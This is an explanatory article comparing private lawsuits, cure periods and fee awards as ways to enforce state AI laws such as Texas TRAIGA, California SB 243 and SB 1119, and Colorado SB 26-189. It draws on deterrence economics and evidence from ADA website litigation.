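# Private Lawsuits and Cure Periods as Ways to Enforce AI Safety Rules

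## How private lawsuits, cure periods and fee awards work, and which AI laws use them

A law regulating AI systems also has to settle who can enforce it. Most binding AI rules in the United States come from state legislatures, which have made very different choices, sometimes for nearly the same duty. Texas and California both require operators of certain chatbots to tell people that they are talking to software. In Texas, only the state can sue, and it must first give the violator sixty days to fix the problem. In California, a misled user can sue immediately and, if she wins, recover at least $1,000 plus attorney's fees.

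In Texas, the attorney general (AG) takes enforcement action. An AG is a US state's chief law officer and often the only person who may enforce its privacy and AI laws. An AG who wins a case can usually collect a civil penalty, which the company pays to the state, and get an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A private right of action is a clause that lets a private person, as well as the government, sue over a violation.

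Whether anyone uses such a right depends largely on money. A missing notice seldom causes a loss that a court could measure, so some laws provide statutory damages, a fixed sum that the company owes for each violation without proof of the size of the loss. The plaintiff still needs standing, which means showing a real injury before a court will hear the case. In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Fee-shifting makes the losing side pay the winner's lawyers. In most of the laws discussed here it favours plaintiffs, so a company pays for both sides if it loses and still pays for its own defence if it wins.

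A cure period is a fixed time in which a company can fix an alleged violation and avoid a penalty or lawsuit. It starts with a cure notice, a letter that names the violation. Legislators often add a sunset, a date on which the cure period stops being available, reasoning that companies need it only while a law is new.

Private suits and cure periods can each fail in a familiar way. Private suits can turn into serial litigation, in which the same few plaintiffs or law firms file many near-identical cases. Cure periods can lead to surface fixes, which remove the visible or cited defect but leave the underlying practice unchanged. The two problems can reinforce each other when a company settles a lawsuit by repairing only the page the plaintiff complained about, because the next plaintiff can sue over another page.

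AI rules are too new to show how often either happens, so most of the evidence comes from older laws on disability access, privacy, labour and the environment. Much of it concerns Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers businesses open to the public. Many courts apply Title III to websites and usually judge accessibility by a technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG).

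### One missing disclosure under three systems

Suppose a licensed counselling practice gives its clients a chatbot to use between sessions. The bot is called Mia, remembers earlier conversations and writes like a person, and nothing on the screen reveals that it is software. Four hundred clients use it, and one of them finds out and is upset. The Texas and California rules below would both cover this practice.

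The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), known as TRAIGA, requires only government agencies and health providers to disclose their use of AI. As a health provider, the practice had to tell each client about the AI system no later than the day treatment began. The upset client cannot sue, but she can file a complaint on a website that the attorney general (AG) has to maintain. The AG may then send the practice a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit is filed. The AG can ask what the system is for, what data went into it, what its known limits are and how the practice monitors it.

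If the AG concludes that the practice broke the law, the AG sends it a letter identifying the provisions at issue and cannot sue for sixty days after that. During that time the practice can add a clear notice to Mia's opening screen, change its internal policies to prevent a repeat, and send the AG a written statement that it has cured the violation and made the policy changes, with documents showing how it cured the violation. If it does all this, the AG cannot sue, so the practice pays nothing, the client receives nothing, and no court issues an order.

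A practice that ignores the letter faces a civil penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers uncurable. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, so a hundred days would cost $200,000 to $4 million. The AG can also obtain an injunction and recover the state's legal costs. The practice would have some advantages in court, including a presumption that it used reasonable care. It also has a defence if it found the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

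A company that sends the AG its written statement and then breaks it faces the lowest penalty band, $10,000 to $12,000, the same as a company that never fixed a curable violation. There is no extra penalty for breaking the statement, which could make fixes less likely to last, though the daily penalty might add to the total if the old practice resumes.

If the practice were in California, the client would be in a much stronger position. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would take the bot for a human, its operator must give a clear and conspicuous notification that it is not human. Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue without first sending a letter or waiting.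 The client could seek an injunction, the greater of her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and reasonable attorney's fees and costs. If the practice added a notice the day after she complained, it would prevent new violations but would still be liable for earlier ones.

It is hard to tell how much the operator would owe, because SB 243 doesn't define a single violation. If the missing notice counts once per client, four hundred clients could claim a total of $400,000. If it counts once per conversation and each client had ten, the total is $4 million. The meaning of "injury in fact" is also open to dispute. The phrase comes from the law of standing, and a client who felt deceived but lost no money would have to persuade a judge that the deception was an injury.

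The fee clause makes her case possible. Say her lawyer works sixty hours at $400 an hour, a bill of $24,000. If she had to pay that herself, winning $1,000 would leave her $23,000 worse off, and she would never file. With the fee clause, the practice pays both the $1,000 and her $24,000 legal bill if it loses, as well as its own lawyers. Nothing in SB 243 lets the practice recover its legal fees from her if it wins.

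The remaining design requires a cure period before a private lawsuit. None of the AI statutes described below uses it, though some environmental, labour and privacy laws do. The client's lawyer writes to the practice, names the missing disclosure and waits, perhaps for sixty days. If the practice adds the notice in time, the client loses the right to sue, or under some versions keeps only a claim for her actual losses. If the practice does nothing, she can sue as under SB 243. Private people decide who gets a letter, so the number of letters no longer depends on the size of the AG's staff. But a fee clause normally pays out only in a lawsuit, so a lawyer whose letter gets the problem fixed usually earns nothing from the company. Much also depends on whether "cure" is drafted to require the practice to tell the other 399 clients that they were talking to software, or only to change the screen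 from now on.

### What AI laws provide

The AI laws in force or soon to take effect with the most detailed enforcement clauses are TRAIGA, SB 243 and two laws from 2026. One is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which regulates automated systems that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public services. The other is California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which protects children who use companion chatbots. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, publishes the text and earlier drafts of SB 1119.

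| Law | Who may go to court | Time to cure | What a violator can owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas TRAIGA | AG | 60 days, with no end date | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, or up to $40,000 a day |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | AG | 60 days, until 1 January 2030 | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| California SB 243 | Any injured person | None | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus fees |
| California SB 1119 | Public prosecutors; a harmed child or a parent | None | $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child to the state; actual damages and fees to the child |

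The act containing Colorado's clause replaced a broader one from 2024, according to the legislature's own summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The older act imposed a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the legislature dropped both after criticism that they would stifle innovation, and also gives the $20,000 ceiling on penalties. From 1 January 2027, the new act mostly requires notice and recourse. A company must tell people that it uses automated decision-making technology, explain an unfavourable decision within thirty days, and offer a way to correct wrong data and request human review. Mia would be exempt, because the act excludes conversational software that nobody markets or intends for the decisions it covers, provided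 that an acceptable use policy forbids using the software for them.

Colorado's cure period protects companies from injunctions as well as fines. The attorney general must send a notice of violation "prior to any enforcement action" and may sue only if the company fails to cure the violation within sixty days of receiving the notice. A timely cure therefore blocks the whole case, including any request for an injunction requiring the company to maintain its fix. If legislators had wanted to spare first offenders only the fines, they could have let the attorney general seek an injunction immediately and applied the cure period only to fines.

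However, the AG does not have to give notice if the AG deems a cure impossible. Nor does the AG have to offer a cure period if the AG "finds and can demonstrate" that a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act does not define "repeatedly", so a company that cured its first alleged violation would surely argue that it does not count, because no court found that the company had broken the law. If the AG discovers a further violation during a lawsuit, curing it within sixty days no longer ends the matter, and a court may treat the cure only as a reason to reduce the penalty.

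Texas is more generous in one respect, because its attorney general must wait out the sixty days before suing over any violation of the act, even one that cannot be cured. The clause also has no expiration date.

Starting in January 2028, Colorado's AG must report to the legislature each year on how many cases the office filed, how many cure periods it offered, how many companies failed to use them and how often a cure was impossible. That would be the first official count of cures under a US law on automated decisions, and legislators could use it to judge whether to renew the cure period. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period, and the whole subsection expires on 1 January 2030. Only the reports due in 2028 and 2029 are compulsory, so the AG does not have to publish figures for 2029, the last year in which companies can cure. The required figures also leave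 out how many companies broke the rule again after curing, which would show whether cures led to lasting compliance or only surface fixes.

Neither Colorado nor Texas lets people sue over a missing notice. A violation of the Colorado act counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which consumers can ordinarily enforce in court themselves, but the Colorado General Assembly disapplied any part of that law that conflicts with the AG's exclusive authority. It left every existing right intact, so a job applicant who believes that software discriminated against her can still bring an ordinary discrimination case. The court must then divide the fault between the software's developer and the company that used it, and contract terms that shift one's liability for such discrimination to the other are generally void. The Texas wording is less clear. TRAIGA cannot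 be the basis for a private suit over a violation of its own rules or of "any other law", and a defendant might try to stretch those last words to block claims under older statutes.

Both states that have legislated in detail on the largest AI models rely on public enforcement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, imposes a civil penalty that the attorney general enforces. The first violation listed in the penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), is a large developer's failure to publish or transmit a compliant document. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. In New York, public officials will enforce the transparency and reporting duties in the New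 York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 contains one private right of action, for whistleblowers. According to Regulatory Oversight, they can sue to enforce their protections but can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees. ADA Title III offers private plaintiffs the same remedies, and it has attracted a great many lawsuits even without damages.

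California departed from its earlier practice when it let users sue under SB 243. A 2018 law, SB 1001, already restricted bots that pose as people to sell something or sway a vote. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, SB 1001 relies on state enforcement and covers customer-service bots, while SB 243 exempts those bots and lets users of companion bots claim $1,000 per violation. The commentator called the private right to sue "a game-changer". The two laws impose much the same duty but are enforced differently, so comparing their results should eventually be useful, although they cover different businesses.

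Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and to require them to notify workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. A worker first files a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and can later sue for damages and lawyers' fees. The department's involvement gives the employer early warning, but the law has no cure period in which fixing the problem would cancel the claim.

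California legislators reconsidered the breadth of SB 243 in SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. As Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, the new law replaces SB 243's three duties towards users the operator knows are minors with a much longer list. An operator must now either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Operators that admit children must, among other things, assess risks before release, switch off persistent memory and push notifications by default, keep a crisis protocol and submit to independent audits.

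Legislators narrowed the right to sue as they expanded the duties. Under SB 243, a minor who never received the AI notice could claim $1,000 without proving a larger loss. Under SB 1119, a child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue only if the child suffered "an actual harm", and can recover only actual damages, legal fees and an injunction. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Earlier drafts allowed punitive damages, which punish the defendant in addition to compensating the plaintiff, but legislators removed them.

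The right also covers only part of the law. A child can sue over the crisis protocol, the protective defaults, the periodic AI notice, the usage reminders and the list of things a bot must not do with children, such as claiming to be human or simulating romantic interest. Only public prosecutors can enforce the rules on risk assessments, published safety policies, advertising and audits. The AG, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. Among these officials, only the AG can ask for an injunction, and none has to offer a chance to cure.

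If one of Mia's users were fifteen, the missing notice alone would not give that user a claim under SB 1119. She might still have one under SB 243, because the new law adds to older remedies rather than replacing them. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the amended section, which keeps the general rule that an operator must correct the impression that a bot is human. The $1,000 remedy for breaking that rule also remains.

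The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the new duties towards children begin on 1 July. Read literally, the two texts leave six months in which the old break reminders and safeguards against sexual content for known minors have lapsed and their replacements have not started. The general notice and the suicide-prevention protocol continue throughout.

Of the AI and privacy bills from that session reviewed in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), all except SB 1119 leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. One of these is SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss people. A Californian dismissed by software will therefore depend on a public agency to enforce the act, while an Illinois worker with a discrimination claim can eventually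 take it to court herself. Another bill, SB 690, ends private suits under the part of the state's wiretapping law that covers pen registers, devices that record whom a person contacts. Plaintiffs had been using that part against tracking tools on websites.

Pending bills could change enforcement again. A New Jersey bill includes a figure of $5,000 per violation. In Congress, a House draft of October 2026 deals with suing AI developers, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Congress could also end state enforcement altogether. When Governor Abbott signed TRAIGA in June 2025, he told the Texas Legislature that a federal bill then under debate would stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate soon removed that clause.

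### The dispute over private suits

The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes private suits, calls them "vigilante actions". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed a later chatbot bill as premature and "problematic in its interaction with SB 243's private right of action", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They had little reason to worry about that interaction while only the state could sue.

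The basic argument for cure periods is that they protect companies that break a rule by accident. Giovanni Capriglione, the legislator who sponsored TRAIGA, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that "as long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties" (IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*). The argument is strongest where the duty is vague, because a company can easily breach an undefined standard in good faith. The California Chamber, for example, complained that SB 947 had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" (quoted by WilmerHale). The argument is weaker for a duty like Mia's, because any operator can find out in a minute whether its chatbot discloses that it is software.

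In testable form, the opponents' claim is that private lawsuits cost companies money without making them comply, while companies that get a letter and some time generally fix the problem and keep it fixed. If the opponents are right, a few law firms should account for most of the cases, and companies that have already settled should keep getting sued. Scans of those companies' products should find the same defects a year later. Companies that received cure notices should seldom need another.

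Supporters of private suits, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, argue that there are too few public enforcers to do the job. In Colorado's act, which covers employers, landlords, lenders and insurers across the state, the General Assembly gave the department of law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that enforcement would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That sum understates what the attorney general can do, because the department has other consumer-protection staff and the duties apply for only half of that fiscal year. Even so, the added staff time is small for work that includes writing the rules, reading complaints, sending notices and checking cures.

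Supporters of private lawsuits claim that where only an attorney general can sue, and must send a notice first, most violators never receive one, so a company loses little by waiting for a notice before it complies. This claim can also be tested. If it is true, outsiders should be able to find many more violations than regulators send notices about. Compliance should also improve when a cure period expires or a private right of action takes effect, and drop when legislators cut damages or fee awards.

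Both claims could be true. Private suits might be repetitive and badly aimed yet still reach far more violators than an AG's office does, and cure notices might work well for the few companies that get one. The choice between the two tools would then depend on how many companies each one reaches, what share of those companies change the underlying practice, and how much of the money goes to lawyers.

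## What economic theory predicts

Whether a letter or a lawsuit makes companies comply depends on what they expect to happen if they ignore a rule. Economists usually begin with Gary Becker's model in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and money on something else. If an offence brings in Y, the punishment is f and the chance of conviction is p, the offender's expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U measures how much the offender values each outcome. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive.

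Complying with an AI rule now costs a company K. If the company waits, it pays nothing unless an enforcer catches it, which happens with probability p. If caught, it pays a penalty F and still has to comply, so waiting costs p(K + F) on average. A company that cares only about average cost will therefore comply now if p(K + F) exceeds K.

Suppose a duty costs $50,000 to meet, the penalty for violating it is $600,000, and the chance of getting caught is one in ten. The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × ($600,000 + $50,000), or $65,000, so the company saves money by complying now. At those odds, any penalty above $450,000 would make complying now cheaper than waiting.

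### Why a right to cure makes waiting cheap

With a full right to cure, the company never pays F. If it gets a notice, it spends $50,000 on the fix and owes nothing more, so the expected cost of waiting is pK, or $5,000. Because p cannot exceed 1, pK cannot exceed K, and even a company that is certain to get a notice loses nothing by waiting. Raising the penalty to $6 million would make no difference to a company that intends to cure.

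Catching offenders takes the time of investigators and courts, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. A right to cure rules out this approach, so deterrence depends entirely on detection.

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, found a similar loophole in a hypothetical system where whoever catches an offender keeps the fine. In their example, a thief steals $10 at a time and faces a $1,000 fine with a 1% chance of conviction, so each theft costs him $10 on average. But if he can turn himself in when an enforcer gets close, he collects his own fine and repays only the $10, which lowers the average cost of a theft to ten cents. A company with a right to cure is in much the same position, since getting caught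 costs it only what it should already have spent to comply.

The best argument for cure periods comes from the same arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 companies are breaking the rule and an agency has enough staff for either 20 lawsuits or 200 letters a year. With 20 lawsuits, each company has a 2% chance of being sued, so the expected penalty for waiting is only $13,000. No company complies in advance, and only the 20 that are sued fix the problem. Sending letters would get 200 companies to fix it. The agency would need to be able to sue about 77 companies a year before the threat of a penalty made the others comply. A cure period therefore sacrifices little deterrence when the agency can sue only a few companies, but a great deal when it can sue enough to make the rest comply. An agency can send letters without being required to, but a mandatory cure period lets companies count on getting one.

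The model doesn't apply to companies that don't know they are breaking a rule. No penalty will deter them, and a letter tells them what they need to know. Becker also allowed for differences in people's willingness to break the law, and many companies will comply even when breaking the rule would be more profitable. The model is useful for companies that know the rule and are deciding when to comply.

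### What restores the incentive

Legislators can restore some of the cost of waiting to comply. The table uses the same figures, so a company complies early only if waiting costs more than $50,000.

| If an enforcer catches the company | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| It pays the full penalty | $65,000 |
| It can always cure | $5,000 |
| It can cure only half of the time | $35,000 |
| It can cure, but still owes $100,000 in damages | $15,000 |
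| It can cure, but the publicity costs it $100,000 | $15,000 |

A sunset on a cure period restores the whole penalty, but only from the date it takes effect. Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025) listed five states whose mandatory cure periods would expire between October 2025 and the end of January 2026, and explained that states had included them to give businesses time to understand new requirements. A company that already understands the requirements can use the time too. Under Colorado's AI act, it could put off spending the $50,000 for three years and, at 5% interest, save about $6,800. If complying also costs $20,000 a year, for instance to pay staff to review automated decisions, the company saves another $60,000, which it doesn't have to give back when it cures the violation.

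The possibility that a violation cannot be cured does less to encourage early compliance than one might expect. A company with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught would comply early only if it expected to lose the right to cure more than three-quarters of the time. It may also be able to dispute what counts as a cure. *So Don't Sue Me*, a blog post by the law firm Wyrick, suggests that after a data breach by an unknown hacker, when nobody can get the data back, credit monitoring or a payment to the consumer who complained might still count as a cure under California's privacy act. Some laws let the enforcer decide whether a violation can be cured. Until the end of 2025, a Connecticut clause reproduced by CounselStack gave companies a chance to cure only if the attorney general decided that a cure was possible.

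California's privacy act also lets some damages survive a cure. Lanstra (2019), in *Exploring the New California Consumer Privacy Act's Unusual Class Action Cure Provision*, explained that after an effective cure a consumer can no longer claim statutory damages but can still claim actual ones. Lanstra's law firm, Skadden (2019), contrasted this with an older California consumer law that has a thirty-day cure period but lets a class action go ahead after the cure. The damages that survive a cure deter violations only if they are large. They could be large after a data breach, but a client who didn't know her chatbot was software has probably lost no money, so she could recover almost nothing under a law that preserves only actual damages.

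Refusing a second cure does little to make companies comply early, because the first cure is still free, but it affects whether they keep complying afterwards. A company that pays $20,000 a year to maintain its fix might consider letting it lapse. A relapse would cost it an average of $2,000 if it could cure again and $62,000 if it could not. In Texas, breaking the written promise to the AG draws only the lowest band of penalties, so a relapse would cost an average of just $3,200 if a court counted it as one violation.

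Bad publicity works only if people hear about the notice. Colorado's attorney general will have to report the number of cure periods but can do so without naming the companies.

Business groups have asked for changes in the other direction. The Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, recommended in its *Privacy Policymaking Report* (2020) that states give companies notice and a chance to cure before any lawsuit or enforcement action, cap penalties and damages, and let only the attorney general enforce the law. In the model, the cure right removes F for companies that cure the violation after notice, the cap reduces F for those that don't, and having a single enforcer lowers p.

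### Settling without repairing

Private lawsuits usually give a company no chance to fix a violation without penalty, but they can still leave the violation in place, because paying the plaintiff may be cheaper than fixing the problem. For example, a shop whose website blind customers cannot use might have to spend $40,000 to defend a lawsuit, $10,000 to settle it or $25,000 to repair the site. Since the shop pays for its own defence even if it wins, settling is cheaper than fighting whether or not the plaintiff has a good case.

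The shop then has to decide whether to repair the site. If a repair would prevent all later lawsuits, it saves $10,000 for each one, so it is worth the money only if the shop expects more than 2.5 of them. A shop that expects a lawsuit every ten years would take twenty-five years to recover the cost. If a repair prevents only 60% of lawsuits, because new pages bring new defects, the shop would have to expect more than four to justify the cost. These figures are only illustrations. Court dockets are the place to check what companies actually pay and how often plaintiffs sue them again.

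If the settlement requires the repair, settling costs the shop $35,000. That is still less than the $40,000 it would spend on winning in court, so it settles and the site improves. If the repair cost more than $30,000, a shop confident of winning would fight instead. A shop that expected to lose would still settle, because losing would mean paying for the repair and both sides' lawyers.

However, the shop can sign the agreement and then do nothing. If there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone checks, the shop would make the repair only if it expected a penalty of more than $225,000 for breaking the agreement. The two sides also have a reason to leave the repair out of the agreement. Dropping it saves the shop $25,000, so the shop could offer the plaintiff an extra $10,000 and both would be better off, but other blind customers would still be unable to use the site. *A Note on the Divergence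 between the Private and the Social Motive* (Spier, 1997) reaches a related result for negligence cases. In its model, the injurer knows how careful it was and the victim does not, and the two settle more often than is good for society.

### When private suits add something

Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, gave two reasons why the number of lawsuits is unlikely to be socially optimal. People who sue ignore the legal costs they impose on others, which can lead to too many lawsuits. They also ignore how their case affects the care other people take, which can lead to too few.

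The same law can lead to lawsuits that do no good and still leave useful ones unfiled. Suppose that $3,000 of the shop's $10,000 goes to its own lawyer and $7,000 to the plaintiff's side, which spent $2,000 drafting a complaint almost identical to its last one. The plaintiff's side has made $5,000 and the two sides have spent $5,000 on legal work, but the website is no better. Without a fee clause, the counselling client would have to spend $24,000 to win $1,000, so she wouldn't sue, even if her case would have led fifty other operators to add a notice.

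Landes and Posner's main result concerns the first kind of waste. A government can save on detection by setting high fines and catching few offenders. But if private enforcers keep the fines, higher fines lead them to spend more on catching offenders, which is the expense the high fines were meant to avoid. Private enforcement in Landes and Posner's model therefore exceeds what the best public system would produce. They added that this did not settle the choice between private and public enforcement, because real agencies may be far from the best public system.

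The problem disappears when victims can easily tell who harmed them. Someone whose contractor fails to turn up knows whom to sue, so the law doesn't need a large penalty to make up for offenders who escape. Landes and Posner thought this explained why governments leave contract and accident cases to private parties but prosecute crimes themselves, since criminals usually hide.

The people affected can see whether a company has met some AI duties but not others. Any user can see whether a chatbot discloses that it is software, but a rejected job applicant can't see how a hiring program ranked her. An agency with the power to demand documents has a much better chance of finding out. California's SB 1119 roughly follows this division, letting children sue over the more visible violations and leaving the others to public prosecutors.

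Private plaintiffs can make visible violations much more likely to be caught. If an agency catches 2% of violators, waiting costs the company in the first example $13,000 on average. If private plaintiffs independently catch 8%, and their lawsuits cost the company as much as the agency's penalty, the total chance of being caught rises to nearly 10% and the average cost of waiting to about $64,000, which is enough to make the company comply.

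Whether private suits improve on agency enforcement depends on why the agency was catching so few violations. Supporters of private suits treat a small enforcement budget as a failure. Landes and Posner suggested that legislatures may keep budgets small on purpose, to prevent too much enforcement. They also pointed out that most rules, read literally, forbid some things that nobody meant to forbid. Police officers ignore trivial traffic offences, but a private enforcer will pursue any violation it can profit from. Like the case for cure periods, this argument is strongest where the legal duty is vague.

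### Bagenstos on serial lawsuits

Samuel Bagenstos (2006), in *The Perversity of Limited Civil Rights Remedies*, argued that the problems critics of ADA lawsuits often blame on greedy lawyers come from the limits that Congress and the Supreme Court put on what plaintiffs can win. ADA Title III gives private plaintiffs no damages, so their lawyers have no award to take a share of and depend entirely on the fees that a court orders the business to pay. Courts set these fees at the ordinary hourly rate and add nothing for the risk of losing. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour and wins 70% of such cases therefore earns an average of $280 an hour.

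Until 2001, most courts awarded fees when a lawsuit prompted a business to change voluntarily, an approach known as the catalyst theory. The Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Buckhannon* and limited fees to cases with a court-approved result, such as a judgment. A business can now build a ramp after someone sues it, have the case dismissed because there is nothing left to order, and pay the plaintiff's lawyer nothing.

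Bagenstos argued that most lawyers will avoid work on these terms, and that the rest will do a great deal of it. The accessibility rules cover details such as the pile of a carpet and the height of a toilet seat. If learning them takes $20,000 worth of a lawyer's time, a lawyer with one case can't recover the cost, while a lawyer with a hundred cases spends $200 on each. Specialists also get better at picking cases they will win. Lawyers who sue out of conviction also have no reason to stop at one business.

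The same incentives explain why lawyers sue without warning. If a warning letter leads the business to fix the barrier before the lawyer files, the plaintiff has no standing to ask for an injunction. Judges and businesses then see a few lawyers filing hundreds of surprise lawsuits and call for tighter limits, which drive out more of the ordinary lawyers.

When Bagenstos wrote, some judges were refusing to award fees to lawyers who had not sent the business a letter before suing, and a bill introduced in four successive Congresses would have required ninety days' notice. Bagenstos replied that disabled people would not find lawyers to write the letters if letters earned nothing, and that a business has little reason to fear a letter from someone without a lawyer. Notice might improve access at the businesses that received it, but over time there would be fewer lawyers to threaten the rest.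 He also thought it fair for the business to bear the cost of enforcement, because the ADA was more than fifteen years old and the government offered free advice on following it.

He wrote that a notice requirement would do little harm if Congress restored the catalyst theory or allowed damages, because lawyers could then send letters without giving up their pay. California's SB 243 partly meets this condition, because a company that adds the missing notice after receiving a letter still faces the $1,000 claims.

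His evidence fits the theory less well than he suggested. California already allowed damages for inaccessible businesses under state law, as he acknowledged in a footnote, yet it had some of the most prolific plaintiffs in the country. One had filed close to 500 lawsuits and another about 1,000. If the lack of damages were the main cause, California should have had fewer serial plaintiffs. The effort needed to learn the rules might explain why it had so many, but that effort would still be needed if Congress added damages. Several of the filers he listed had also started in 1998, three years before *Buckhannon*.

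He may also have overestimated the risk that a business will escape by making a quick repair. In the earlier example, the repair costs $25,000 and a settlement costs $10,000, so the shop would rather settle. His account works best for cheap repairs, such as fixing a sign or a parking space.

The largest gap is that Bagenstos gave no count of the businesses that removed their barriers after a lawsuit. He made a good case that most of the businesses had broken the law, and even the notice bill's main sponsor told a hearing that "it is hard to prove the lawsuits are frivolous if violations do exist." Bagenstos also complained, fairly, that judges and members of Congress named no examples when they accused lawyers of taking money and leaving the barriers in place.

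His remedy for such deals was to require the parties to publish every settlement in a searchable database. Other plaintiffs are not bound by the agreement, so they could see that a business had paid without making the repair and sue it again. In the settlement model, publication would lead the business to make the repair by raising the expected number of further lawsuits above 2.5. It could also lead to several more rounds of lawsuits before the business made the repair.

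### Predictions that data can test

- Where companies have a right to cure, many should wait, and compliance should jump shortly before the right expires. If compliance is just as high from the start as in states without a cure period, the model exaggerates how closely companies calculate.
- Companies that receive a cure notice should nearly always fix what it names. They should relapse more often where they can cure again. The fixes may also be shallow if the letters concern only what an outsider can see, as in New Jersey, where nine of the ten letters in Troutman's *Data Privacy Law Enforcement* (2026) faulted how the company's privacy notice explained people's rights.
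- Most companies that settle one accessibility lawsuit should leave their websites much as they were. Those that have faced three or more, or have signed an agreement that somebody checks, should do better.
- When legislators raise damages or fees, a violator's chance of facing a lawsuit should rise, according to Landes and Posner. Bagenstos's theory adds that more lawyers should take cases and more of them should write before suing. When legislators cut awards, the remaining cases should end up in fewer hands.
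- A duty to give notice before suing should reduce the number of lawsuits under either theory. If lawyers earn nothing from a successful letter, they should also send few letters, and violations should persist. If they can collect a fee for it, letters should be common and lawsuits rare.

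## What court records show about ADA website lawsuits

Plaintiffs filed more than 22,000 federal lawsuits over inaccessible websites between 2017 and 2025. These cases offer a first test of whether a few filers bring most private suits and whether companies that settle go on to fix the problem. Dockets, which list the events in each case, are good evidence about the filers but poor evidence about whether companies fix their websites, because most cases end in a private settlement whose terms never reach the court.

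### What a plaintiff can win

In a typical complaint, a blind plaintiff says she tried to buy a particular product with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, and failed because pictures had no text descriptions or a button worked only with a mouse. Title III lets her seek an injunction and her lawyer's fees, but not damages. *Planting Carrots for Change* (Rhodes, 2026) traces this limit to a compromise. The ADA's drafters got a law that covers nearly every business open to the public, and business groups got remedies no stronger than those in the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers hotels and restaurants. The US attorney general can seek damages and civil penalties, but only over a pattern of discrimination or an issue of public importance.

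Any money for the plaintiff comes from state law. Perry and Liegel (2023) write in *Preserving Protections* that California's Unruh Civil Rights Act makes every ADA violation a state violation too, with a minimum of $4,000 for each, and that New York lets plaintiffs recover their actual damages. They add that a business that wins can recover its legal fees only if the claim was frivolous or groundless. A plaintiff's lawyer therefore risks little beyond unpaid time.

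No federal rule sets a technical standard for private websites. In 2024 the Justice Department made version 2.1 of WCAG the standard for state and local governments, but it has since postponed the deadlines to April 2027 for larger governments and April 2028 for smaller ones. Vu (2026), who defends businesses in ADA cases at the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, expects no new rules for businesses before the Trump administration ends. Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether Title III covers a business that exists only online. Rhodes counts three that require a link to a physical place and two that don't. A company therefore has no test it can pass to prove that its website complies. In that respect, the ADA's website duty is more like an AI rule that requires reasonable care than one that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is software.

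### How many lawsuits there are

The count with the best-explained method comes from Vu's firm. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) found 3,117 website lawsuits in federal courts in 2025, 27% more than the 2,452 they found in 2024. They search a news service's descriptions of new court cases for keywords, then read thousands of results and remove those that aren't about accessibility. They acknowledge that they miss cases whose descriptions lack the keywords.

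Other trackers' totals differ widely, mainly because they cover other courts. The *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* from UsableNet, a company that sells accessibility services, gives a total of 5,114 for the same year. Lawyers in California must send their accessibility complaints and demand letters to the California Commission on Disability Access, whose *Annual Report to the State Legislature* (2026) lists 1,107 that mentioned a website.

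| Who counted | What they counted in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Website lawsuits in federal courts | 3,117 |
| UsableNet | Website, app and video lawsuits in federal courts, to 15 December | 3,195 |
| UsableNet | The same in New York and California state courts | 1,919 |
| California Commission on Disability Access | Complaints and demand letters that mention a website barrier | 1,107 |

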